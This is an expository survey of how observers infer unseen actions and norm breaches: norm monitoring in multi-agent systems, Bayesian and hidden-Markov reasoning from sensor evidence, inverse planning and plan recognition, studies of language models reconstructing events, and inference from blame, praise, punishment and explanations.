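Criado and Such require reconstruction to be *sound*, meaning that the monitor never reports a breach that did not occur. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, proves correctness and soundness for a later version of the monitor. Criado assumes that actions have definite effects, that only the agents' actions change the state of the world, that the monitor knows the initial state, and that its observations may be incomplete but are never wrong.

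When such assumptions fail, the monitor can wrongly report that a robot broke a norm. Suppose a caretaker picks up r3 in office e and puts it down in a, and a camera then films it leaving a. The monitor will report that r3 moved into an occupied office, because its model contains no caretakers. It will make the same report if r3 sets off for f, which is free, but a steering fault takes it to a. It will also do so if r3 reaches f but a camera mistakes r2 for r3 as r2 leaves a.

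The case against r2 depends on every robot having to move at every step. If robots may wait, r2 could have stayed in d, which the norm allows, so the monitor can no longer prove a breach. The case against r3 still holds, because r3 must have got from e to a somehow. Neither identified breaches nor discovered ones are therefore always more certain. The certainty of each depends on which alternatives the monitor has ruled out.

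Observations sometimes reveal that a model is faulty. If a camera had filmed r3 leaving c at the second step, no combination of moves would have fitted the record, since no corridor leads from e to c. That would have shown a fault in the model or the cameras. The caretaker causes no such contradiction, because the model contains an explanation that fits the record but is false.

The simulations measured how many breaches the monitor missed. They could not show how often a faulty action model would cause false accusations in practice, because the simulated robots followed the same model that the monitor used.

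### Why omissions are harder to establish

Some norms require an action instead of forbidding one, so to detect a breach, the monitor has to show that the required action did not happen. Under Criado and Such's definitions, the monitor reports a breach of a prohibition as soon as it knows of one forbidden action, but it reports a breach of an obligation only when it knows what every agent did and none of them performed the required action. One known action can be enough to show that an obligation was fulfilled, but the monitor must know what every agent did to show that nobody broke a prohibition.

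Criado and Such ran random simulations in which an ordinary monitor detected 20 per cent of breaches in small scenarios, even when the chance of observing an action was zero. They explain that sometimes no agent could act. The monitor could see that all the agents were idle, so it knew what each had done and could conclude that nobody had met an obligation. In large scenarios it detected only 2 per cent of breaches, because so many agents are rarely idle at once.

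The definition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a norm requires some robot to enter office c during the first step. The monitor has seen r1 go to b and deduced that r3 went to a. It does not know where r2 went, so the verdict under the definition is "unknown". But r2 could only have gone to a or e, so nobody entered c and the robots broke the norm. A monitor could deduce more omissions if it checked whether each unseen agent could have performed the required action.

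Even with this improvement, omissions remain harder to establish. If the robots have ten steps in which to visit c, one filmed visit proves that they complied, but to prove a breach the monitor must rule out a visit by any robot at any step. This is easier when the duty falls on one named robot, because the monitor then has to account only for that robot.

### Adding monitors, changing norms and choosing whom to watch

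Reconstruction works with fixed norms and cameras. If it leaves too many breaches undetected, a designer can try to change the norms or the cameras.

The most direct remedy is to add monitors and combine what they observe. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) represents a monitor by the set of histories it cannot rule out. Two monitors together leave only the histories that neither can rule out. In one of the paper's examples, two monitors that are each inadequate for a norm become adequate when combined. The example is abstract, but it fits a rule that exactly one of two guards must be on duty. A monitor that sees only one guard's post can never tell whether the guards are complying, but two monitors that each watch a different post always can if they combine what they see.

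It matters that the monitors report separately, because a single device that signals only whether both guards are present cannot distinguish one guard from none. Combining monitors also carries a risk, since if one wrongly rules out what actually happened, the combined monitor does too.

When more monitors would cost too much, the designer may be able to change the norm. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) consider a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and a camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor cannot enforce this limit because it cannot distinguish a lawful 60 from an unlawful 70.

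Alechina and colleagues replace the forbidden condition with the widest one that the monitor can recognise and that lies entirely within the original. Here, the new norm bans exceeding 70. Anyone who breaks it has also broken the old norm, so the monitor accuses nobody unfairly, but it misses drivers at 70. If the norm is instead an obligation to drive at 60, the method widens what counts as compliance to driving at 60 or 70. They prove that any other rewriting that avoids unfair accusations misses at least as many breaches. Finding the best rewriting can take exponential time.

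This approach makes the norm enforceable by giving up part of it, which may be acceptable for a speed limit. A monitor that has to enforce somebody else's laws as they stand can still choose where to direct its attention. Criado and Such, in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, describe a monitor that can watch only a few agents at a time and begins by working out what each agent could do next. If an agent has only one possible action, the monitor takes that action for granted and does not watch. It ranks the other agents by

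(actions that might bear on a norm / all possible actions) × (actions that certainly would / all possible actions).

An action bears on a norm if it would break a prohibition or fulfil an obligation. The two fractions can differ because the monitor may not know whether the norm applies at that moment.

For example, three people use a shared file system that forbids opening a file somebody else has open. The first user can only log in. The second has file f1 open and can upload it, download it or close it. None of these actions is forbidden, so the second user's rank is 0. The third can log out, open f1 or open f2. Opening f1 would certainly be a breach, so the third user's rank is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If the monitor can watch only one person, it should watch the third.

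In simulations with up to 100 agents, a monitor that watched a random 40 per cent of them detected 26 per cent of breaches, and one that used the ranking detected 43 per cent. Criado and Such also applied the method to more than 2,900 real American rules on the confidentiality of patients' records, using simulated doctors who chose at random whether to check the law before sending data. A monitor that watched a random 40 per cent of the doctors detected 40 per cent of the breaches, and one that used the ranking detected 57 per cent.

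Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi also study which monitoring equipment to install. In an example from Criado, a smart home has norms against changing the thermostat and against opening the window while the air conditioning is on. A window sensor costs 1, a device that monitors the air conditioning and thermostat costs 5, and the budget is 5. The window sensor detects when somebody opens the window, but if the air conditioning may have been switched on unseen, the monitor cannot tell whether opening the window is a breach. The other device detects every change to the thermostat but cannot detect an open window. With a budget of 6, the owner could install both and enforce all the norms.

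The ranking in *Selective Norm Monitoring* treats an agent's possible actions as equally likely, and initially treats all agents as equally prone to break norms. Criado and Such suggest giving more weight to agents the monitor has caught before. These estimates affect only where the monitor looks, and the monitor still reports a breach only when it can prove one.

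## How does an observer choose between several possible actions?

When an observer can't prove which action an agent took, she can still use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is.

Suppose a factory's permit forbids it from discharging untreated waste into a river, but the factory does so on 5 per cent of days. A gauge downstream gives a high reading with probability 0.9 on a day with a discharge and 0.1 on a day without one. An inspector finds one high reading.

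Out of 1,000 days, 50 have a discharge, and the gauge reads high on 45 of them. It also reads high on 95 of the 950 other days. So 45 of the 140 high readings, or 32 per cent, come from a discharge. In odds form, prior odds of 1/19 times a likelihood ratio of 9 give posterior odds of 9/19. The gauge detects nine discharges in ten, but most high readings are false alarms because discharges are rare. Courts have sometimes confused these two proportions, as a later section describes.

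### When a second reading helps

If a second, independent gauge also reads high, the inspector can multiply the odds by 9 again. The odds become 81/19, a probability of 81 per cent. Independent means that once we know whether there was a discharge, knowing one reading doesn't help us predict the other.

Now suppose rain causes the false alarms by washing dirt from the fields into the river. The gauges stand side by side and always agree. If the first reads high, the second will too, whether or not the factory discharged anything. The second reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a discharge stays at 32 per cent.

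The gauges can also be partly dependent. Suppose they are independent on days with a discharge, but on other days, when one gives a false alarm, the other does too half the time. Two high readings then have probability 0.81 with a discharge and 0.05 without one, so the probability of a discharge given both readings is 46 per cent.

A weather report would help the inspector more than a second gauge that always gives the same reading as the first. Suppose rain always produces a high reading, nothing else causes false alarms, and the factory is equally likely to discharge in wet and dry weather. If the day was dry, a discharge must have caused the high reading, but if it rained, the gauge would have read high anyway, and the probability of a discharge returns to the base rate of 5 per cent.

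### When an explanation is missing

The inspector can also go wrong by leaving out a possible cause. Suppose the two gauges are independent again, but a farm upstream lets slurry into the river on 15 per cent of days. Slurry affects the gauges exactly as a discharge does, and a day with both is no more likely to give a high reading than a day with one. The table shows the probability of a discharge assigned by an inspector who does not know about the farm and by one who allows for it.

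| High readings | Farm ignored | Farm included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 18% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 97% | 26% |

More gauges make it almost certain that the river is polluted, but they can't show who polluted it. The second inspector's estimate never rises above 26 per cent, however many gauges she adds, while the first inspector becomes more confident with each one for no good reason. To identify the polluter, either inspector needs evidence that would differ between the two causes, such as a sample taken between the farm and the factory.

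### Combining earlier and later evidence

What a factory does on one day is often related to what it does on the next, and a *hidden Markov model* can represent this. Each day the factory is in one of two *hidden states*, discharging or clean, which the inspector can't see. The state produces a visible *emission*, here the gauge reading, with a known probability. The model also needs the probability of moving from each state to the other. It is a Markov model because tomorrow's state depends only on today's.

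Suppose a factory that is discharging one day will discharge again the next with probability 0.8, and one that is not discharging will start the next day with probability 0.01. There is now only one gauge. It reads high on Monday, is out of order on Tuesday and reads high again on Wednesday. The inspector wants to know whether the factory discharged on Tuesday.

The *forward pass* works from the first day towards Tuesday. Monday's reading gives a 32 per cent chance of a discharge on Monday. The chance of a discharge on Tuesday is therefore 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.01, or about 26 per cent.

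The *backward pass* works from the last day back to Tuesday, calculating how probable the later readings are for each state the factory could have been in. If the factory was discharging on Tuesday, the probability of a high reading on Wednesday is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it was clean, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. Wednesday's high reading is thus almost seven times as probable if the factory was discharging on Tuesday, which raises the probability that it was from 26 per cent to 71 per cent. A low reading would have reduced it to 9 per cent.

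In general, for a state x on day t,

P(x on day t | all readings) ∝ F_t(x) × B_t(x)

F_t(x) = P(e_t | x) × Σ_w P(x | w) F_{t−1}(w)

B_t(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) P(e_{t+1} | y) B_{t+1}(y)

e_t is the reading on day t, while w ranges over the states of the day before and y over those of the day after. F is the forward quantity and B is the backward one. On the first day, F is the base rate of the state times the probability of the reading. On the last day, B is 1. A day without a reading contributes a factor of 1. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the inspector divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

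Each pass goes through the days only once. This saves a lot of computation, because a factory with two possible states has more than a billion possible histories over 30 days.

The model assumes that each reading depends only on that day's state. Three days of rain would break this assumption, since they could cause three false alarms that the model counts as independent evidence. The inspector can correct this by adding the weather to the hidden state, which gives four states instead of two.

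### Inferring actions from aims

The inspector may have years of records to estimate her probabilities from, but someone trying to work out what one person did on one occasion usually has none. The observer can instead assume that the person was trying to achieve something and went about it fairly sensibly.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turn this assumption into a calculation. They first model how an agent with a given goal would choose:

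P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is higher the less it is expected to cost the agent to reach the goal that way. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always chooses the best. Bayes' rule then reverses the model:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose somebody walks around a wall that has a gap in it. She is equally likely beforehand to be going to A or B. The two routes to A are equally long, but going through the gap would save two steps on the way to B. If each step lowers utility by 1 and β is 2, a person going to B would walk around the wall only about 2 per cent of the time, so the probability that she is going to A is 97 per cent. If β is 0.5, a person going to B would walk around it 27 per cent of the time, and the probability of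 A is only 65 per cent.

Once the observer has probabilities for the goals, she can work out probabilities for actions she has not seen. Baker and colleagues predict future moves by calculating what an agent with each goal would do and weighting the results by how probable each goal is. The observer can use the same reasoning to infer moves she missed.

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of dots moving through mazes, each with three marked goals, and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The model that best fitted their ratings, with a correlation of 0.97, allowed the alien to change its goal on the way. A model with one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82.

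In a second experiment, another 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point. Their task resembles the question about Tuesday's discharge. The model with changing goals is in effect a hidden Markov model in which the goal is part of the hidden state, and it uses moves from both before and after that point. Its inferences correlated with the participants' judgments at 0.95, compared with 0.57 for the model with a fixed goal.

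A much simpler rule, which assumes that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. The two approaches differed clearly only on some paths. For example, when an alien had gone around a wall instead of through a gap and its latest move fitted both A and B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Under the simple rule, A and B were about equally likely because the rule does not account for the detour.

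### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, apply the same idea to longer sequences of actions, some of which the observer has not seen. For each possible goal G, they run an ordinary planning program twice. The first run finds the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions O in the right order. The second finds the cheapest plan that reaches G without doing so. If Δ is the cost of the first plan minus the cost of the second, then

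P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

A goal explains the observations poorly if an agent pursuing it would have had to act inefficiently to produce them. If every plan for the goal includes the observed actions, an agent pursuing it is certain to perform them. The observer uses Bayes' rule to combine these likelihoods with the goals' prior probabilities.

In one of their examples, an agent walks across a grid towards one of six goals. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. After six moves, the shortest route to goal A that fits the agent's path has a length of about 11.2, while the shortest that doesn't fit has a length of about 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for A but only 0.8 for C. If β is 1 and the two goals were equally likely beforehand, C is about seven and a half times as probable as A. An earlier version of the method, which accepted only perfectly efficient plans,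 would have ruled out all six goals because the agent's full path was not the shortest route to any of them.

Ramírez and Geffner show that an observer loses information by considering only how much effort the observed actions add to the most efficient plan. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. One goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. The move is efficient for all three goals, but an agent heading for either of the other two could just as efficiently have started sideways. The move is therefore stronger evidence for the goal directly above.

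They tested the method on six kinds of problem, with between 10 and 100 per cent of the agent's actions visible. In one set, the agent was stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a tenth of the actions visible, the true word was always among the most probable, but on average six words tied for first. With half visible, about two tied. The results depended on the planning software. With a fast planner that accepted the first plan it found, the method never ranked the true word first when a tenth of the actions were visible.

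The formula is an approximation because it uses only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, but the correct figure is one quarter if the agent chooses among the four at random.

### Misjudging the agent

Both methods can mislead an observer who is wrong about the agent's aims or competence. Suppose the factory sends its waste to a treatment works by lorry, and 5 per cent of drivers dump it in the river instead. A camera records a lorry on the river road. Drivers can reach the dumping place only by this road, but it adds 6 kilometres to the journey to the works. If each kilometre lowers a route's utility by 1 and β is 0.5, an honest driver would take the river road about 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this driver dumped the waste is then 53 per cent.

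If the driver is new to the district and chooses routes badly, a β of 0.1 may describe him better. An honest driver with that β would take the river road 35 per cent of the time, so the probability of dumping falls to 13 per cent. The inspector's figure of 53 per cent depends partly on her assumption that he knew the way.

The inspector may also have missed one of the driver's aims. Suppose 10 per cent of honest journeys include a stop at a café on the river road. The probability of dumping is then 27 per cent, even for drivers who know the district. The café has the same effect as the farm upstream, because it is an innocent explanation that the inspector left off her list.

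An observer who mistakes someone's aims may also see them as incompetent. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter. A model that allows her only one fixed destination can only represent her movements as erratic. Similarly, in their first experiment, the model with a fixed goal matched people's judgments best when β was 0.5, while the model with changing goals did so at 2. With a fixed goal, the aliens' detours could be explained only by a low β, which meant that they were poor at reaching their goals.

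### Reconstructing events from physical traces

Inverse planning and plan recognition both start from actions that the observer has seen. But often she has only a trace that the agent left behind. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) studied how people reason from a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor of a room.

In their model, an agent enters through a door d, walks to a goal g and drops crumbs somewhere on the way. The probability of the resulting scene s is

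P(s | d, g) = Σ_t P(s | t) × P(t | d, g)

where t ranges over all the paths the agent could have taken. The second factor comes from a model of planning like Baker and colleagues', so efficient paths are more probable. The first factor describes how actions leave traces. The agent is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on its path, so P(s | t) is 1 divided by the length of the path if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 otherwise. Crumbs on a path of five steps are therefore twice as probable as crumbs at the same spot on a path of ten. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities of the doors and goals.

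In the first experiment, 40 participants saw 23 pictures of rooms with three goals and up to three doors. They rated how likely the person was to have come through each door and headed for each goal. Their average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also tested a statistical model that used only simple features of the rooms, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.49, although the researchers had trained it on the participants' answers.

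Another 160 participants also learned which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. They combined these base rates with the position of the crumbs much as the model did, with a correlation of 0.91.

The second experiment asked 40 people to draw the path they thought the person had taken. The model explained the drawings far better than an assumption of aimless walking did, although people drew inefficient paths more often than it predicted. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also calculated the proportion of drawn paths that used each door and reached each goal. These proportions correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment, which came from different participants. This supports their view that people infer doors and goals by reconstructing the path, though it does not prove that the raters had imagined paths.

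In the third experiment, each room contained two piles of crumbs, and 40 participants judged whether one or two people had been there. The correlation was lower, at 0.76. People differed most from the model in rooms where one answer was only somewhat more probable than the other.

These correlations measure how closely people agree with the model, not how often either would be right about a real room. The experiments also made the task easier than usual, because participants knew that somebody had been in the room and, in the first experiment, that the person had walked straight to one of three goals. Real traces take more knowledge to interpret. Lopez-Brau and colleagues give the example of a single bare apple tree in a row of trees full of ripe fruit. They also describe vervet monkeys that don't treat a python's tracks as a sign that one is near, even after seeing pythons make such tracks.

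In another version of their manuscript, Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that inference from blame works the same way, with people's reactions as the trace instead of crumbs. The next section discusses this kind of inference.

### How well AI models reconstruct unseen events

In *MARPLE*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared how well people and computer programs work out which of two simulated agents caused a particular change in a household, such as the laundry machine being turned on. Each agent carries out a chore or other everyday activity. The observer knows the result from the start, watches both agents step by step, and scores higher for identifying the responsible agent sooner.

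One program learned how each agent usually behaves and simulated 100 continuations for each agent to see how often they led to the result. Some versions also received sounds, such as footsteps, and descriptions of what the agent was about to do. The other program was GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The table shows how much of the agents' activity each program needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy.

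| | Familiar homes | New homes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 48% |
| Simulation with vision, sound and language | 58% | 81% |
| Simulation with vision only | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 95% |

The simulations did much worse in new homes because what they had learned about the agents' behaviour did not carry over well. They also did worse when the two agents behaved alike. A simulation that used only vision needed about 40 per cent of the activity to reach 60 per cent accuracy when each agent always did its own chore, but 85 per cent of the activity when each agent did the other's chore 40 per cent of the time.

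GPT-4 tended to look for changes in the agents, such as whether they were carrying something. In the shower and laundry scenarios, two of the five, only the surroundings changed, and GPT-4 failed to settle on the right answer even at the end. The comparison with people is rough, because only two people took part, both experts, and they saw everything from the beginning, while GPT-4 saw only two consecutive moments at a time.

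Tests on detective stories give a mixed picture of how much language models have improved. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved fewer than 40 per cent of a set of mystery puzzles published in 2023, well below human performance. In another test, the later GPT-4o named the culprit in 84 per cent of the stories, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). Those stories came from published fiction by authors such as Agatha Christie, so the model may have seen some of the solutions in training. Changing the characters' names lowered its score by only 1 to 3 per cent, but a model could still recognise a famous plot.

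Models have more trouble when they have to collect the evidence themselves. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) describes puzzles in which a model must ask questions to find out what happened. Models often asked about facts the puzzle had already given. They also overlooked key evidence and invented details in their conclusions.

Two newer studies test how well models reconstruct actions from physical evidence. In *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026), models describe what a person did 30 seconds earlier using thermal and ultraviolet images, which can show traces of an event after an ordinary camera no longer can. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, while weaker models struggled to connect leftover heat with particular materials. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to infer what happened outside a physical system from how the system responded inside. The models sometimes misread the images or the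 physics, and sometimes failed to combine the evidence or put the separate actions together correctly.

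## What do blame, praise and punishment reveal about an unseen act?

People give blame, praise and punishment depending on what somebody did, so a listener can use them to learn about an act they didn't see. In an example from Davis and colleagues, Andrew, Amanda and George get a failing grade on a group project, and Andrew blames George more than he blames Amanda. If asked who didn't try very hard, most people will say George, although they know nothing else about his work.

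Davis and colleagues propose a model in which a speaker knows what happened and assigns blame accordingly. The listener has a rough idea of how people assign blame and uses Bayes' rule to infer from the speaker's judgement what probably happened.

Suppose that either George or Amanda slacked, and that the listener considers the two equally likely beforehand. Andrew would blame George more with probability 0.8 if George slacked and 0.3 if he worked hard. Then

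P(George slacked | Andrew blames George) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

(The paper prints 0.72.) The lower figure matters as much as the higher one. If Andrew blamed a hard-working George only 5 per cent of the time, the probability after the same accusation would be 94 per cent.

To test whether people draw such inferences, Davis and colleagues gave 50 participants 15 short stories in which somebody blamed one person more than another, and asked which of the two had a certain characteristic. The stories covered five things that earlier research had linked to blame: ability, effort, knowledge, intention and social role. In one story, two friends fail to answer a text message asking for a lift from the airport, and only one of them has seen it. The researchers predicted that participants would say the friend who got more blame had seen the message. On average,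 participants chose the predicted person in 13.16 of the 15 stories, and a majority did so in every story.

The questions made this inference easier because each story asked about only one factor that could explain the blame. Andrew might blame George more than Amanda because George tried less, was the abler student, or knew about a deadline that Amanda had missed. A listener who hears the blame without a question has to divide the probability among all these explanations, so she may be fairly sure that George did something worse than Amanda without knowing what it was.

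### Working out a route from praise

The stories showed which person people would choose, but not how much a given amount of praise or blame should shift their judgement. Davis and colleagues therefore based their second experiment on a favour whose effort they could calculate. Nicholas picks up a coffee for his colleague Matthew on the way to the office. He crosses a grid map, where a quiet square takes 1 unit of effort and a busy one takes 3.

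On one map, Nicholas crosses 20 quiet squares and one busy square, so his journey costs 23. Going straight to the office would have cost 13, so the favour cost him an extra 10. If people accept a cost only when they value the result more, Nicholas must have valued doing Matthew this favour at more than 10. The model predicts that he deserves more praise when this minimum is higher.

Fifty participants rated how much praise people deserved on 48 such maps. Their average ratings correlated at 0.68 with the total cost of the journey, 0.92 with the extra cost, and 0.93 with a combination of the two. The extra cost alone best described the ratings of 31 of the 50 participants.

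Another 50 participants then learned that somebody had received low, medium or high praise, and judged which of two routes the person had taken. The first group's ratings predicted these judgments well, so the second group had a good idea of how other people give praise. But the second group paid more attention to total length than the first group had. Total length alone predicted their answers slightly better than extra length alone.

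Such a difference can lead a listener to infer the wrong route. In one pair of maps, David makes either a long journey that costs 15 and takes him past the coffee shop anyway, or a short one that costs 6, which is 4 more than going straight to the office. If he receives low praise and the speaker praises extra effort, he probably made the long journey. A listener who thinks that praise depends on the whole journey would conclude that he made the short one. Davis and colleagues suggest that some participants may have compared total lengths because these were easy to read off the maps, whereas to find the extra cost they had to work out an alternative route for each map.

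### Working out actions from blame in a group

The third experiment comes closest to inferring an unseen action. Three fishermen sell their catch in a village and share the money equally. Trees have fallen across the road, and they can't sell anything until it is cleared. Each man must choose between fishing and clearing trees. His strength, from 1 to 3, is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can remove. The men know one another's strengths and the number of trees, but they can't talk before choosing.

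Davis and colleagues first asked 59 people how much each fisherman was to blame when the group earned less than it could have. The ratings depended on how clearly a man had made the wrong choice and on how close his choice came to changing the result. A model using both factors correlated with the ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the first factor alone and 0.73 for the second alone.

Another 50 participants saw scenes with missing information and learned whether each fisherman had received low, medium or high blame. (The researchers excluded 40 others who failed attention checks.) In one scene, a man of strength 3 and two men of strength 1 went fishing, and participants had to infer how many trees blocked the road. They usually answered one tree when the two weak men got high blame and the strong man got low blame, and three when the blame was reversed. These answers make sense because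 a weak man could have cleared one tree, but only the strong man could have cleared three.

In a harder scene, participants didn't know what two of the fishermen had done or how many trees there were. They inferred that both men had gone fishing and that one tree blocked the road. The third man was a clue because they knew he had gone fishing, and he would have deserved high blame for that choice if there had been two or three trees. Information about one person's blame can therefore help people infer what others did.

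Across all the scenes, the model with both parts again predicted the answers better than either part alone, although it was wrong about some scenes. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used shortcuts instead of Bayes' rule. The cases were hypothetical, with nothing at stake, and the participants knew how each situation worked. The researchers had no independently known truth to compare the answers with, so, as with the cookie crumbs, a close fit with the model does not show how often people would be right.

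### Biased accusers and repeated accusations

The participants knew almost nothing about who was assigning the blame, but in ordinary life it matters a good deal who is judging. Davis and colleagues point out that glowing praise for Tom's performance means less from his mother than from an independent observer. Someone may also praise a poor effort to encourage a better one, and a listener who does not know this will overestimate the effort.

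Blame is weaker evidence when it fits the accuser's bias than when it goes against it. Suppose Andrew has a grudge against George, and blames him 98 per cent of the time if George slacked and 85 per cent of the time if Amanda did. (All figures in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is then 1.15, compared with 2.7 if Andrew were impartial, and his accusation raises the probability that George slacked only from 50 to 54 per cent. But if Andrew blames Amanda despite his grudge, the probability that she slacked is 88 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if an impartial Andrew had blamed her.

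The listener is usually unsure whether the accuser is biased. If she thinks there is an even chance that Andrew has the grudge, his accusation makes it 61 per cent probable that George slacked. It also raises the probability of the grudge to 62 per cent, because a man with a grudge would be more likely to blame George.

More accusers strengthen the case only if they add evidence of their own. If three impartial classmates each saw the work and judged it independently, their accusations would make it 95 per cent probable that George slacked. If two of them were only repeating what Andrew told them, and would have repeated whatever he said, the probability would stay at 73 per cent, as with the two gauges in the previous section that always agree. If all three saw the work but had Andrew's grudge, the probability would reach only 61 per cent. Davis and colleagues did not study how people combine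 several accusations, and list this as a question for future research.

### Judging the act and the punisher together

A punishment raises the same problem, because it may be severe either because the act was serious or because the punisher is harsh. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers work out both at once. In their model, an authority chooses a response p by weighing how well it fits the act against what it does to the person who receives it. Leaving out the scaling constants,

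U(p) = a × J(p) + b × T(p)

P(p | w, a, b) ∝ exp(β × U(p))

P(w, a, b | p) ∝ P(p | w, a, b) × P(w, a, b)

Here w is how wrong the act was, and J(p) is highest when the harm done by the punishment just offsets the harm done by the act. T(p) is the effect on the target, which becomes more negative as the punishment gets harsher. The weights a and b are how much the authority cares about justice and about the target, respectively. If b is negative, the authority wants the target to suffer. The second line is the choice model used in inverse planning, and the third is Bayes' rule.

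The wrongness of the act affects the calculation only through J(p). If a is zero, the authority would choose the same punishment whatever the act was, so an observer who knows that a is zero can learn nothing about the act from the punishment.

This example uses invented figures to show how the same punishment affects different observers' beliefs. A newspaper reports that a university has suspended a student but does not say why. A fair university would suspend 90 per cent of students who had done something serious and 10 per cent of those who had done something harmless. A university hostile to the student would suspend 80 per cent in both cases. The table shows what four readers believe before and after they read the report.

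| Reader | Act serious: before | Act serious: after | University fair: before | University fair: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the university | 50% | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| Distrusts the university | 50% | 58% | 30% | 21% |
| Thinks the student harmless | 10% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Thinks the student dangerous | 90% | 95% | 60% | 61% |

None of the readers has reasoned badly, though the first learns a lot about the act and the second very little. The last two trusted the university equally at first, but the suspension makes their views diverge.

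Radkani and Saxe tested these predictions with 100 American adults. They used imaginary societies with unfamiliar acts and punishments so that participants would have no prior opinions about them. Participants judged how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority, first without knowing how the authority had responded, and then for no punishment, a mild one and a harsh one.

When participants believed the authority cared about justice, they judged punished acts much more wrong than unpunished ones, and harshly punished acts worse than mildly punished ones. When they believed it did not care, the difference between punished and unpunished acts was roughly half as large, and more of them answered "I don't know". When they were confident the act was harmless, punishment barely changed their view of it, and they concluded instead that the authority cared less about justice.

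*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 358 participants in the first of three studies, and found similar results. Participants again learned less from punishment by an authority that did not particularly care about justice, though the study estimated that about half the difference between punished and unpunished acts remained. They also saw an authority as biased in the offender's favour when it did nothing about an act they knew to be wrong.

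In both sets of experiments, participants knew which act the authority was responding to and had to infer how wrong it was. Someone trying to identify an unseen act usually knows how serious various acts are but not which one occurred. The same model should still apply. If a fair head teacher sends a pupil home for a week, fighting is a better guess than talking in class. But the experiments did not test this inference, and a punishment that fits several offences doesn't show which one occurred.

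Even a harmless punishment can be informative. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people interpret punishment as a message, whereas many theories assume they respond to it as a simple incentive. Their participants expected harmless punishments that conveyed a message to work as well as harmful ones. In *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022) model punishers as considering what observers will conclude about their values and motives. An authority that punishes partly to look tough reveals less about the act than one that considers only the act.

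### What a chosen explanation reveals

People who comment on an outcome often give a cause instead of assigning blame. They rarely mention every cause, and a listener can learn from the one they pick. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and who knows one subject well and the other badly. After she gets in, she says it is because she passed anatomy. Most listeners will guess that anatomy was the subject she knew badly.

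They can guess this because people choose causes consistently. People tend to cite the more unusual of two events if the outcome needed both, and the more normal one if either would have been enough. Gerstenberg and Icard had shown this earlier with clips of two balls, each with a barrier to get past. One barrier let balls through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Participants named the ball that was unlikely to get through when the result required both balls, and the likely one when a single ball was enough.

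Kirfel and colleagues found that people can use this pattern in reverse. Participants who knew whether the outcome needed one event or both could infer whether the cited event was normal, and those who knew whether that event was normal could infer how many events the outcome needed. Both results held whether "abnormal" meant rare or against a rule.

A listener can therefore infer a breach from an explanation that doesn't mention one. Suppose a computer crashes after Ana and Ben both log on, and only one of them had permission. A colleague who knows what happened says that it crashed because Ana logged on. If the computer crashes only when two people use it at once, Ana was probably the one without permission. If a single user is enough to crash it, the same remark suggests that Ana had permission and Ben didn't. A listener who is mistaken about how many users it takes to crash the computer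 will suspect the wrong person.

The inference also assumes that the speaker knows the facts and is trying to be helpful. The evidence so far comes from simple cases, and the slides of *Causal Inference from Explanation* note that Kirfel and colleagues did not consider speakers who cite several causes together. The pattern may have a more general reason. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), several familiar features of explanations follow from how conversation works, if "because" conveys that one thing depended on another.

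### When the observer does not know the rule

All these inferences require the observer to know the norm, at least roughly. Suppose a visitor hears that a guard has reprimanded somebody inside a building. The person was probably wearing a hat if the norm forbids hats indoors, and probably bareheaded if it requires them. A visitor who doesn't know the norm can conclude only that the guard objected to something.

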